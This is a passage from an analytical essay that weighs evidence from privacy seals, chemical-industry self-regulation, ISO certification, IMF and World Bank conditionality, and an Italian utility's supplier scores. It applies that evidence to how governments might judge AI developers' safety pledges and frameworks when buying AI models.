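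The same signature seems to be better evidence of commitment in some countries than in others. Rajna Gibson Brandon and colleagues, in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (2022), compared institutional investors in many countries and found that outside the United States, signatories had better ESG scores than non-signatories. American signatories did no better than other American investors, and those that had joined late, sold mainly to the public or recently earned poor returns did worse. Joining late was also a bad sign at TRUSTe.

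Kim and Yoon studied American funds, so the two results are compatible. Gibson Brandon and colleagues attribute the American result partly to commercial motives and to doubts about whether the law allowed investors to put ESG first. A signature can therefore be informative when signers have other reasons to keep their word, but it is much less informative when they sign mainly to win new business.

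### Form without function

The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call reforms that exist mainly in appearance *isomorphic mimicry*. The comparison comes from biology, where a harmless snake can protect itself by having the colours of a venomous one. They argue that a government can win money and approval from donors by copying the visible features of a successful state. For example, it might pass a procurement law or open an anti-corruption agency while contracts keep going to the same people.

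Mimicry differs from cheap talk because the government has spent money on the agency, and a donor who visits will find an office with staff. It doesn't require deceit, since the officials who drafted the law may have believed in it and the donor may have asked for nothing more. It persists because the donor rewards what it can see, and the agency's office is easier to see than its work.

The counterpart in AI would be a safety framework that has every expected heading but never affects a release. It might name a dangerous capability but give no test for it. Or it might give a test but let the product team choose when to run it, and the team runs it after the launch. A company could also appoint a safety committee that receives the results but has no power to delay a release.

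Readers could not see any of this in the published text. A government that required a framework before awarding a contract would receive one from every bidder, and some bidders would have copied the structure from a rival. To learn more, it would have to ask what test result would stop a release and who in the company could order that. It could also ask for an example of a test result that had changed the company's plans. A sincere new developer may not have an example yet, so the lack of one would not prove mimicry.

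### Whether outside checks help

Defenders of pledges can reply that TRUSTe and the early Responsible Care were badly designed. Both relied on members' own reports and almost never punished anyone. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a Tuck School of Business page, King argues that effective programmes are backed by pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance.

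Edelman's study offers some support. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had about three dozen rules on privacy and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Of its 287 sites in the sample, 3 (about 1%) were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for sites without the seal. That difference is too small to rule out chance. The estimate for complex sites is unclear, because Edelman writes that the advantage held there but the printed coefficient indicates the opposite.

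In nuclear power, an industry body was backed by a real threat of punishment. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies and weak competition, so Rees's case study can't show how much of the success came from the threat of punishment.

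Research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more systematic. A facility gets the certificate only after an outside audit. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado review the evidence in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013). The two studies they consider most systematic, by Potoski and Prakash in 2005 and Toffel in 2006, found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Another study, by King and colleagues in 2005, found no link between certification and lower emissions. Several earlier studies were favourable but relied on questionnaires, some probably answered by the managers who had chosen to seek the certificate.

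In 2002 the industry responded to criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by pointing to a new management system and to outside verification of a new security programme. From 2005 the association required every Responsible Care member to have outside auditors certify its management system, with first audits due by the end of 2007. If self-assessment had been Responsible Care's main weakness, members should then have improved relative to other companies.

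*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members of a voluntary program with non-members, before and after the program introduced third-party certification. It found that the change had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

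The design of the audits may explain part of this. Auditors checked that a company had processes for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. They did not require it to keep pollution below any particular level, so a company could pass with a well-documented system and unchanged emissions. Such outside certification can confirm the form that Andrews and his colleagues describe without testing the function. The programme also had less left to add, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities, compared with 13% in 1988.

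But ISO 14001 audits also examine management systems, so the design of the audits can't fully explain why two studies of that standard found a benefit. The facilities in those studies had chosen to seek a certificate, whereas Responsible Care imposed one on companies that were already members. A facility that planned to cut its pollution would have found an audit less burdensome, and researchers can match facilities on size and past emissions more easily than on managers' plans. The certificate may therefore have marked out facilities that were going to improve anyway. If so, a government could learn more about AI developers from an optional audit than from a compulsory one, even if neither changed what the developers did.

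Strict checking also costs whoever runs the scheme money. TRUSTe collected a fee for each site it certified and nothing for those it refused. BBBOnLine was more demanding, built up a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates before it closed its privacy programme to newcomers. A government that buys AI models does not depend on fees from developers and deals with a few dozen companies at most, so it could examine each of them far more closely than either programme examined a website.

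## The case that pledges matter because they bind afterwards

A pledge can make a developer act more safely even if it reveals nothing about that developer. Suppose a company has publicly promised to run a safety test and would gain 50 by skipping it. If breaking the promise would cost 70 in fines and lost customers, the company is better off running the test, however careless it was when it signed. This works only if breaches are discovered often enough. If half of them go undiscovered, the expected loss is 35, and the company skips the test.

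TRUSTe and Responsible Care in its early years almost never punished members, so a fairer test of this view needs a promise with serious consequences for breaking it, and data on both the actors that made it and those that did not. Political scientists have debated one such promise, in the treaty that governs the IMF, since 2000.

### Governments that accepted Article VIII

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied Article VIII of the IMF treaty. A government that accepts it promises not to restrict everyday international payments. If an importer owes money abroad, for example, the government must let it obtain the foreign currency to pay. IMF members may choose whether and when to accept the obligation, but they cannot withdraw afterwards. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach.

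Simmons expected investors and traders to punish governments that broke their word. Article VIII gives them a clear standard, and regular IMF consultations make a government's policy visible, so a government that violates the standard should find it harder to attract business.

The data covered 133 countries for an average of about 20 years each. In similar economic conditions, a government that had not accepted Article VIII had an estimated 87% chance of restricting payments, compared with 69% for one that had. The gap was widest two years after a country had last imposed restrictions, at about 27 percentage points, and fell to about 2 points after five years. Simmons concluded that the promise helps governments through the first fragile years of an open policy, which then tends to sustain itself.

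Pressure from the IMF doesn't seem to explain the result, since governments using IMF credit restricted payments more often than others. Signatories were far more likely to break the obligation when other signatories in their region were doing so. Simmons suggests that investors cannot easily punish many governments at once, and may read a widespread breach as a sign of hard times rather than bad faith. An AI pledge could lose its force in the same way if several leading developers broke it together.

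### Separating the promise from the government that makes it

The governments that signed might have kept payments open anyway, just as facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate might have cut their pollution anyway. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) argued that this largely explained Simmons's result. Simmons had acknowledged in a footnote that governments do not accept Article VIII at random, but had not corrected for it.

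In the data, signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed and non-signatories in 76%. But governments had usually changed their policies before they signed. The share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. After von Stein allowed for economic conditions, governments in those four years behaved no differently from governments that had already signed. This is partly because the IMF generally urged members to remove their restrictions before signing.

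Simmons had compared governments in similar economic conditions, but some reasons for signing are hard to measure, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets. von Stein therefore modelled the decision to sign and the decision to restrict payments together. In simplified form:

inclination to sign = measured conditions + μ

inclination to restrict payments = measured conditions + ε

Here μ and ε stand for everything the researcher cannot measure. A minister's belief in open markets raises μ and lowers ε, so the two are negatively correlated. An ordinary regression doesn't account for that correlation, so its estimate of the treaty's effect includes the effect of the minister's beliefs. Among signatories, von Stein estimated the correlation at −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among non-signatories it was −0.34, which could have arisen by chance.

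Von Stein estimated the effect of signing by predicting how an average non-signatory would have behaved as a signatory. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country opened up, and had almost no effect from the second year on.

If von Stein is right, signing Article VIII did little to hold governments to their word, but it still gave investors information, for the reason Spence gave. A government had to give up most of its restrictions before it could sign, and those unwilling to do so stayed out.

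### The reply

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Usually only governments that expect to comply will sign, but even they can meet an unforeseen crisis that tempts them to break their promise. A government that has staked its reputation on the promise will then try harder to keep it. They added that some of the improvement before signature may be an effect of the treaty, if governments were preparing to comply. Von Stein had considered this explanation and doubted it, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signature.

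They also found a technical fault in von Stein's equation for signing, which included a variable that equalled 1 only in years after a government had signed. Because this variable predicted signature almost perfectly, the standard method has no valid solution, even if the software prints one. The model's estimated probability of signing was above 99.9999% for 1,232 observations.

Selection also did not explain most of the gap between the two studies. When Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model with both correlations set to zero, the effect one year after the last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Much of the remaining difference came from how each study allowed for the time since a country's last restriction. This weakens von Stein's case, but it also weakens Simmons's, because a reasonable change in method unrelated to selection removed a large part of the original effect.

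Simmons and Hopkins then tried a method that depends less on such choices. They paired countries that had signed with countries that had not but had similar economies and the same recent record of restrictions. They also compared countries' openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, as evidence of political will. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, these countries were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a plausible range from 4 to 43 points. The method can't rule out that an unmeasured difference between the countries explains the result, and the range is too wide to settle the size of the effect.

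Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, returned to von Stein's approach but made fewer assumptions about how the unmeasured factors behave. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by about 6 points among signatories, an effect that lasted at least ten years, and would have reduced it by about 10 points among non-signatories. They read this as evidence of screening, since the governments that stayed out were those that would have had to change more to comply.

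They assume that signatures by a country's neighbours affect its payment policy only by making it more likely to sign. Simmons's finding that governments copy their neighbours' restrictions gives some reason to doubt that. Even so, their estimate of a small, lasting effect seems the most credible of the four, because their method allows for unmeasured motives without the technical fault in von Stein's.

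AI safety pledges probably bind less tightly than Article VIII. Developers can withdraw from most of them, their wording is often vague, and no body like the IMF publishes a yearly list of who is complying. If Article VIII, which has none of these weaknesses, changed behaviour by only about 6 points, a safety pledge would probably have a smaller effect unless the penalty for breaking it was much larger.

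### A model of pledges in an AI race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled how large the penalty for breaking a pledge might need to be. Two developers race to build a dominant AI product over about 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost it 1, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The two share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it earned.

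If both developers are safe, each earns 1 per round from the market, after the cost of precautions, and half the prize, which is worth 50 per round. That makes 51. If one skips precautions while the other does not, it earns 2.4 per round from the market and wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per round. If it has a 60% chance of disaster, it keeps this 152.4 only 40% of the time, for an average of 61. The full set of payoffs at that level of risk is:

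| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer takes precautions** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer skips them** | 61 | 30.8 |

With these numbers, when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, each developer earns more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both took them. Above that range, developers take precautions without a pledge. Below it, they skip precautions and earn more on average as a result.

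Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to be safe before the race starts. The promise holds only if both agree. A developer that refuses faces no penalty for skipping precautions, but if a developer promises and then skips them, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. In the main version of the model, the penalty cuts the cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so it falls behind a developer that takes precautions.

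The model follows a population of 100 developers that tend to copy the highest earners among them. In the lower part of the dangerous middle range, the most successful developers promise to be safe, keep the promise with anyone who also makes it, and punish those who break it. They skip precautions when a rival won't promise, so a reckless developer can't exploit them by refusing. In the upper part of the range, developers that are safe without a promise do best. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that promise and then cheat survive. When an institution imposes the penalty, halving it also makes the pledge less effective in the middle range.

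At low risk, developers that openly refuse to promise come to dominate. Han and colleagues regard this as an advantage over punishing all unsafe conduct, which would discourage useful risk-taking. But their measure of the collective good counts only what the developers earn. In their model, a disaster wipes out a developer's profits and harms nobody else, so a 30% chance of one can count as acceptable. If they had included harm to the public, the range in which society needs safe conduct would have been much wider, and many developers in it would be free to refuse the pledge.

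The model also assumes that everyone notices a broken promise immediately, so it can't show that real AI pledges work. It does show that they would need quick detection and a penalty large enough to cancel the advantage of cheating.

### When a pledge becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, penalizes developers for breaking their own safety promises. It applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

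SB 53 lets developers decide much of what goes into their safety frameworks but holds them to what they write. If a company writes that it will run a certain test before every release and then skips the test, it has broken the law. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but it does require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects certain employees who report dangers.

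The $1 million penalty is small for the largest developers. CSET puts OpenAI's revenue in 2025 at roughly $13 billion a year, so the fine equals about 40 minutes of revenue. By itself, it would not cancel the advantage of launching a month before a rival. A lawsuit might harm the company more by revealing internal documents or alarming customers.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

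Older federal laws can also apply to safety promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive customers, without having to prove intent. It has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy policies. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

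Under the False Claims Act, a federal contractor is liable if it knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement that matters to the government's decision to pay. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows of the fraud can bring the case and keep a share of the money. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to win federal contracts. An AI developer that falsely certified a safety test to win a federal contract could face the same kind of suit.

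However, a broken promise is not automatically a false claim, because a developer may sincerely promise to test its models and later change its mind. It is easier to hold the developer liable if it keeps certifying that it has done the tests. The government can also weaken its own case by continuing to pay when it knows of a violation. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that this is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter to officials. A ministry that repeatedly excuses missed safety tests may therefore find it harder to sue over the next one.

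By December 2026, no authority appears to have publicly penalised an AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, under SB 53 or any of these older laws. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. The FTC had acted against false claims about AI products. In December 2024, for example, it announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which it accused of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial-recognition software had no racial or gender bias. That case concerned what a product could already do, which is easier to check than whether a company followed its own procedure before a release.

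### Developers that rewrite their promises

A developer with a duty to follow its own framework can escape that duty by changing the framework. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A pledge therefore restrains a developer only when the penalty for breaking it and the penalty for withdrawing it both exceed what the developer would gain. In the example at the start of this section, a company gained 50 by skipping a test and lost 70 by breaking its promise. If it can first withdraw the promise and lose only 20 from bad publicity, it will do so, skip the test and gain 30 overall.

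SB 53 somewhat discourages developers from rewriting their safety frameworks. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so customers and journalists can see what the company dropped and when. But the law doesn't require the company to wait before acting on the new version or to get anyone's agreement.

The threat of a penalty may also lead developers to promise less. Von Stein makes a similar point about treaties, where high compliance may mean only that governments signed agreements that required little of them. A developer's lawyers might replace "we will not release the model" with "we will consider further safeguards", and the company could then comply fully without delaying a launch.

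Under Article VIII, by contrast, a government that runs into difficulty can ask the IMF's Executive Board to approve temporary restrictions, so the government does not decide for itself whether they are justified. A ministry that buys AI models could copy this arrangement by writing one version of the developer's framework into the contract and requiring its own consent to any change. The developer could still publish a weaker framework for everyone else, but it would have to run the tests it originally promised the ministry.

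## The case for judging by past conduct, and what IMF lending shows

A ministry that writes a developer's safety framework into a contract still has to choose the developer. Some people think it should judge candidates by how well they kept earlier promises and give little weight to anything they sign or do to win this contract.

A track record can be informative because it may include times when a promise was hard to keep. An observer can learn more from seeing a developer keep a few such promises than from seeing it keep many easy ones. Suppose 30% of developers are committed, and that committed developers keep hard promises 90% of the time while the others keep them 40% of the time. An observer who sees a developer keep three hard promises should raise the estimated probability that it is committed from 30% to about 83%. If the promises were so easy that committed developers kept 98% of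 them and the others 95%, three kept promises would raise the estimate only to 32%.

AI developers have short track records, but the World Bank and the IMF have lent repeatedly to many governments and scored how well those governments did what they agreed to.

### Choosing governments that already want to reform

In the 1980s much development aid moved from paying for roads and dams to paying for changes in policy. The World Bank did this through adjustment loans, given in return for reforms such as freer trade or the sale of state companies. Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, asked why some of these reforms succeeded and others didn't.

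They started with 272 loans completed between 1980 and 1995 and found enough data on 182. The Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the Board and not to the managers who make the loans, had already judged each one. Its evaluators asked whether the reform had happened, which is a better test than whether the government had met a list of conditions. The evaluators judged that 65 of the 182 programmes, or 36%, had failed. Economic data gave these judgments some support. Three years after the programmes ended, inflation had fallen by about 33 percentage points more in the successful cases than in the failed ones.

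Successful and failed programmes differed in their politics. Voters had elected the government in 50% of the successful cases and 32% of the failed ones, and government crises were nearly three times as common in the failed cases. The Bank's efforts differed less. Its staff spent an average of 141 weeks preparing each successful loan and 128 weeks preparing each failed one. They spent more time supervising the failures, 101 weeks against 69, probably because the Bank sent more people to loans already in trouble.

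To allow for that, Dollar and Svensson looked for factors that influenced how much effort the Bank made but had no direct effect on the reform. They then found no evidence that anything under the Bank's control changed the chance of success. They concluded that "the role of donors is to identify reformers not to create them".

This is good evidence for choosing recipients carefully, but only indirect evidence for judging them by whether they kept past promises. Dollar and Svensson predicted success from a government's political circumstances, not from its compliance with the terms of earlier loans. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to those circumstances might be who controls the company and whether anyone can overrule its chief executive.

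All 182 reform programmes came with a loan, so the data can't show whether a loan helps a sincere government bind itself to reform. Dollar and Svensson thought it could, but that the Bank had undermined the effect by paying out almost all adjustment loans in full, even when governments had not met the conditions. Private investors had little reason to be impressed by a loan, because the Bank also lent to governments whose reforms failed.

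### Scoring suppliers in Rome

A buyer can also announce in advance that it will record how suppliers perform and use the record to award future contracts. In *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016) studied an Italian company that did this under a scheme they helped to design.

Acea supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome. It hires contractors to maintain its power grid and used to choose them by price alone. In 2007 its engineers listed 136 safety and quality items that an inspector could check at a worksite. Inspectors began recording the results on tablets. A few months later, Acea told its contractors that it would turn the results into a reputation score and use the score to help decide who won future work.

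Before the announcement, contractors met about 25% of the requirements. By the first auction that counted reputation, they met more than 80%. Compliance later stayed at around 90% for at least ten years. Nearly all active contractors improved, and they improved most on the items with the most weight in the score.

Contractors can raise a score without doing better work, so the researchers also looked at results that Acea did not score. Long blackouts became less common among Acea's customers, both in absolute terms and relative to customers of other Italian electricity companies. Acea had left its water service out of the scheme, and leaks there did not decrease.

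Prices did not change significantly overall. They fell at first, apparently because contractors could earn a score only by winning work, and rose once most contractors had a good score. Decarolis and colleagues valued the fall in blackouts at €6.6 million and the expected reduction in fatal accidents at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year.

The scheme worked mainly by changing how contractors behaved. Some contractors left, but they resembled those that stayed, and their departures did not coincide with Acea's announcements. The scores therefore did little to sort careful contractors from careless ones. Once most contractors met 90% of the requirements, Acea could have learned little from a high score about how a contractor would behave if the scoring stopped.

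Acea held only 36 auctions that counted reputation. Its lawyers feared that these auctions broke European procurement rules, so the company went back to choosing by price. But it kept the inspections and gave inspectors the power to block payment when they found serious violations. The threat of losing payment may explain part of the lasting improvement.

A government could try the same approach with AI developers if it awarded contracts often enough for a score to matter and could list safety practices that an inspector could check. Acea's contractors had a steady supply of new contracts to compete for and a list of 136 specific requirements to meet.

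### Whether prior actions predict later conduct

When the IMF doubts a government, it can rely on the government's record or ask for new proof in the form of prior actions. According to the IMF staff paper of 2002, the average programme had fewer than 0.5 prior actions a year in 1987–90 and more than 5 in 1997–99. The median rose only from 0.3 to 1.5, so a few countries had very long lists.

The staff used programmes from the 1990s to test whether these lists worked. They scored each structural condition 0 if the government had not carried it out, 1 if it had done so late and 2 if on time. A country's average score measured how well it had implemented a programme.

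Countries with low scores in their previous programme faced more prior actions in the next one. In stand-by arrangements, the IMF's usual short-term loans, a score one point lower was associated with about seven more prior actions. But the number of prior actions was unrelated to how likely a programme was to stop early or how well the government carried out the remaining conditions.

A country's previous score didn't predict stoppages either. Political conditions, including government stability, did help predict them, which agrees with what Dollar and Svensson found at the World Bank.

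The IMF's *Review of the 2002 Conditionality Guidelines* (2005) applies a more demanding test to 42 programmes approved between 2000 and June 2004. IMF staff reasoned that if prior actions kept out governments that did not intend to reform, the governments that completed them should implement the rest of their programmes about as well as other borrowers, even if they had done badly before. The staff left prior actions out of the implementation score because a government has to complete them to get its loan.

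Programmes in which prior actions made up a larger share of the conditions at approval went slightly worse. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the later score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.05 lower for the IMF's ordinary loans and 0.04 lower for its cheap loans to poor countries. A programme with a 60% share would be expected to score only 0.2 lower than one with a 20% share.

Past implementation again predicted later implementation only weakly. A country that had scored one point higher in its previous programme scored, on average, 0.18 points higher in the next one, but a link at least that strong would arise by chance about 18% of the time. This result doesn't support judging by track record, though 42 programmes are too few to rule out a useful relationship. The score is also crude, since it counts a small administrative change as much as a sweeping reform.

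A year later, Uma Ramakrishnan and Alun Thomas, two IMF economists who had written parts of the 2005 review, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their working paper, *The Incidence and Effectiveness of Prior Actions in IMF-supported Programs*, linked prior actions to better compliance with other conditions. They considered prior actions set at the start especially useful for screening. Medium-term economic growth was also higher when more of the prior actions came at the start of a programme and fewer came later, but the total number made no significant difference.

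The two results are hard to reconcile. Both tests took account of each country's record and looked at prior actions set at the start, so neither factor explains the difference. The disagreement is greatest for ordinary loans, where the 2005 review found the strongest negative link and Ramakrishnan and Thomas found the most support for screening. With samples this small, a different set of programmes or another way of measuring prior actions might reverse the sign of the result. The IMF's evidence therefore doesn't establish whether prior actions identify committed governments.

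### Why doubtful borrowers get longer lists

It is difficult to learn more from these comparisons because the IMF asks for the most prior actions when it trusts a government least. Suppose it asks a trusted government for 2 prior actions and a less trusted one for 12. The trusted government carries out 80% of its other conditions. The less trusted one carries out 60%, but would have carried out only 50% without the prior actions. Someone comparing the two would find worse conduct where the list was longer, even though the longer list had improved conduct.

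Screening can produce the same figures. Suppose the list of 12 conditions deters the least willing governments, and those that remain carry out 60% of their conditions, compared with the 50% the whole group would have carried out. The list has then selected for better governments, but they still do worse than the trusted ones.

IMF staff recognised this in 2005, writing that prior actions might fail to screen out weak performers, or might only bring a programme that was likely to fail up to an acceptable minimum. They tried to separate these explanations using factors that might influence the number of prior actions without directly affecting implementation, such as inflation and the government's budget balance at the start. The method was not strong, because neither factor was significantly linked to the share of prior actions in their own analysis, and high inflation could easily make the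 later reforms harder to carry out.

Whether the IMF requires prior actions also depends on politics. Argentina scored only 1.0 for its structural reforms in a short programme that began in January 2003, yet the programme that followed in September had no prior actions. IMF staff explained that the government lacked the capacity to act quickly and needed time to build support. Argentina's score had risen to 1.5 by March 2004, but further delays followed, and the IMF had completed no more reviews by the time of the 2005 paper.

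A buyer of AI would face the same problem in checking whether its own requirements had worked. If it requires more tests from developers it distrusts, those developers may have more accidents than the others even if the tests prevented some. It could learn more by setting the same requirement for all developers of a similar size, or by choosing at random which of the developers it distrusts must run the extra tests.

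### Romania and Ukraine

Romania is the IMF staff's main example of prior actions that worked. Five of its earlier programmes had gone off track by the time the IMF approved another in 2001. During the new programme, Romania had to complete 48 prior actions, including 12 in the energy sector, 7 on privatisation and 7 on restructuring banks. It was the first programme Romania completed. The IMF staff wrote that the prior actions had helped the government overcome groups that profited from the old arrangements. The government supported the tougher conditions because it wanted to make its reforms easier to carry out and more credible.

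Ukraine's 1997 programme also had a long list of prior actions, 45 a year, the most of any in the IMF staff's 2002 paper, but it went off track. The government then had to complete another 30 at the start of the next programme, in 1998, to show that it was committed. Bulgaria had almost as many prior actions as Ukraine in 1997, and the same staff described its programmes as having succeeded after a shaky start.

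The length of the list therefore can't explain who succeeded. Romania's own history supports this. Prior actions made up 13 of the 21 structural conditions in its failed programme of 1999, compared with half in its successful programme of 2001. The government may have been more willing to reform by 2001, or the 2001 list may have included the reforms that mattered most. One country's experience can't show which explanation is right, and the account of Romania's success comes from the lender that set the conditions.

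Romania also shows the risk of relying only on track records. A lender that refused every government with five failed programmes would have turned Romania away just before it succeeded. After that success, the IMF did not reduce its demands much. Romania's next programme, in 2004, had 27 prior actions by the time of the first review, because IMF staff thought prior actions were an effective way to get reforms done.

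### Trial periods

A lender can let a government with a poor record, or none, build a new one before lending it anything. In a staff-monitored programme, a government agrees on policies with IMF staff, who then check whether it carries them out, and the IMF lends no money in the meantime. A government that completes the programme can ask for a loan but has no right to one.

The IMF approved 29 of these trials between 2000 and September 2004, and 10 led to a funded programme. Governments scored about 1.5 for implementation in those later programmes, against an average of about 1.4 for all IMF programmes. The difference is small, but the IMF uses trials mainly for countries with weak records, so matching the average was a good result. In the staff's other tests, long lists of prior actions had not brought weak performers up to that level.

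A trial may be more informative than a prior action because it takes longer. A finance minister can sometimes push a single law through parliament in a week, but a government has to keep following its policies for months without being paid to pass a trial. During that time, a government that only wants the money has more chances to give up or make a mistake.

But ten cases is a small sample, and three of the later programmes began in 2004 or 2005, so their scores covered only an early period or were not yet available. The IMF also gave no loans to countries that failed their trials, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse with a loan than the countries that passed. The trial may have identified committed governments, or it may have given officials practice in carrying out a programme.

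Trials are also of little use to a borrower that needs money urgently. In most cases the IMF did not use one for Romania because the country faced immediate difficulty paying its foreign bills. An AI developer is less likely to face such an emergency. A health ministry could spend a year using a new developer's model only for routine letters while it checks whether the developer reports faults and tests each update as promised. If the developer does so, the ministry could let it bid for work with patient records. However, the developer would know it was on trial and might behave better during that year than afterwards.

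### What a bad record proves

Lenders and buyers who rely on track records also have to decide what a failure means. It most obviously suggests that the borrower was unwilling or unable to keep its word, but the lender may also have asked for too much.

Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and Stubbs (2018), in *Unimplementable by design?*, studied 668 IMF programmes from 1980 to 2009 and found that 62% stalled at some point because of implementation problems, including 34% that never resumed. Because most programmes stalled, a single interruption is weak evidence about whether a particular government was sincere.

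Reinsberg and colleagues blame the way the IMF designs its programmes. Several departments comment on each programme, and each department wants to include the reforms it cares about most. No department bears the full consequences of making the list too long. Programmes with more conditions had a larger share of them waived, even after the researchers allowed for economic shocks and the country's situation when the programme began. The share of structural conditions that the IMF waived rose from about 5% in the mid-1980s to about 30% in the mid-2000s.

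They also found no reliable link between political instability and compliance, contrary to earlier research. This weakens the case for choosing borrowers by their politics, but it doesn't directly contradict Dollar and Svensson, who measured whether reforms succeeded, not whether governments met the IMF's conditions. A government can meet many minor conditions without reforming, or reform despite missing several.

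The IMF tried to reduce the number of structural conditions on its loans after 2000, but its Independent Evaluation Office found that programmes had about 17 a year both before and after the change. In the foreword to its report *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*, the office's director called for fewer conditions and for programmes better suited to each country's abilities and politics.

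A good record can also mislead. Among programmes that the IMF approved in 1998–2000, 56% stopped for good before they were due to end, compared with 27% of those approved in 2001–03 that had ended by December 2004. The rate might have fallen because governments became more reliable or because the IMF became more forgiving. IMF staff warned that the data would not give a clear answer, because a programme stays on track only if the IMF decides that it has. To compare two AI developers, a buyer would need to know how difficult their promises were and whether earlier customers had excused any failures.

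Even an accurate record has little effect if nobody acts on it. Easterly (2005), in *What did structural adjustment adjust?*, looked at the 20 countries that received the most adjustment loans from the IMF and the World Bank between 1980 and 1999. None had both achieved reasonable growth and brought all the distortions in its economic policies under control. Poor results, then, did not stop the lenders from lending again. This does not show that the loans failed, because countries in lasting trouble ask for more loans.

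Marchesi and Sabani (2006) argue that the IMF's threat to stop lending isn't fully credible to borrowers, partly because the IMF deals with the same countries repeatedly. A government that expects another loan whatever it does has less reason to protect its record. Acea's contractors, by contrast, improved after the company told them that their scores would affect who won its next contracts. A ministry that depends on one AI developer for a vital service would find it hard to convince that developer that its record would affect the next contract.

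### Conditions that weaken commitment

Some critics think conditions can damage the commitment they are supposed to reveal. *Ownership* is the IMF's term for a government's willingness to take responsibility for a programme. *IMF Conditionality and the Local Ownership of Reforms*, a preliminary draft by Konstantinidis and Reinsberg (2019), argues that conditions can crowd out ownership.

In their model, a government knows that a reform will cost it votes but is unsure how much good the reform will eventually do. The lender knows more about the benefits but can't tell how strongly the government believes in them. Making the loan conditional on the reform weakens the government's belief that the reform is worthwhile. The government may then do just enough to get the loan, and the reform may not last.

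Greece's parliament approved the country's third rescue programme in 2015 with 222 votes out of 300, more than either earlier programme had received. But the prime minister later took responsibility for signing a text that he said he did not believe in. An observer who looked only at the vote would have greatly overestimated the government's commitment.

In this case, however, the government disliked the programme from the start, so the conditions may not have reduced its commitment. Konstantinidis and Reinsberg's measure of ownership has the same problem. They estimate what a country would have done without a programme and treat ownership as high when the programme requires something similar. By that definition, ownership is always low when a lender asks for a large change, even if the conditions had no effect on what the government believed. They also present their evidence from Cyprus,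 Greece, Ireland and Portugal only as an illustration.

Romania is a counterexample, since its government wanted strict conditions to use against opponents at home. Conditions might help in this way when some of the people in charge already want the reform. For instance, a safety team at an AI company could tell its managers that the company would lose a contract if it skipped a test. But at another company, engineers who used to look for any dangerous behaviour might start running only the tests listed in the contract.

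IMF staff saw some sign of the second problem in their 2005 review. They suggested that programmes with many prior actions might falter because governments had carried out the actions "to the letter, but not in spirit" and neglected the follow-up work. A buyer could reduce this risk by asking each developer to propose its own tests and explain why they suit its model. The buyer would then have to judge whether each proposal was good enough, which is harder than checking a list.

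### New firms, new leaders and higher stakes

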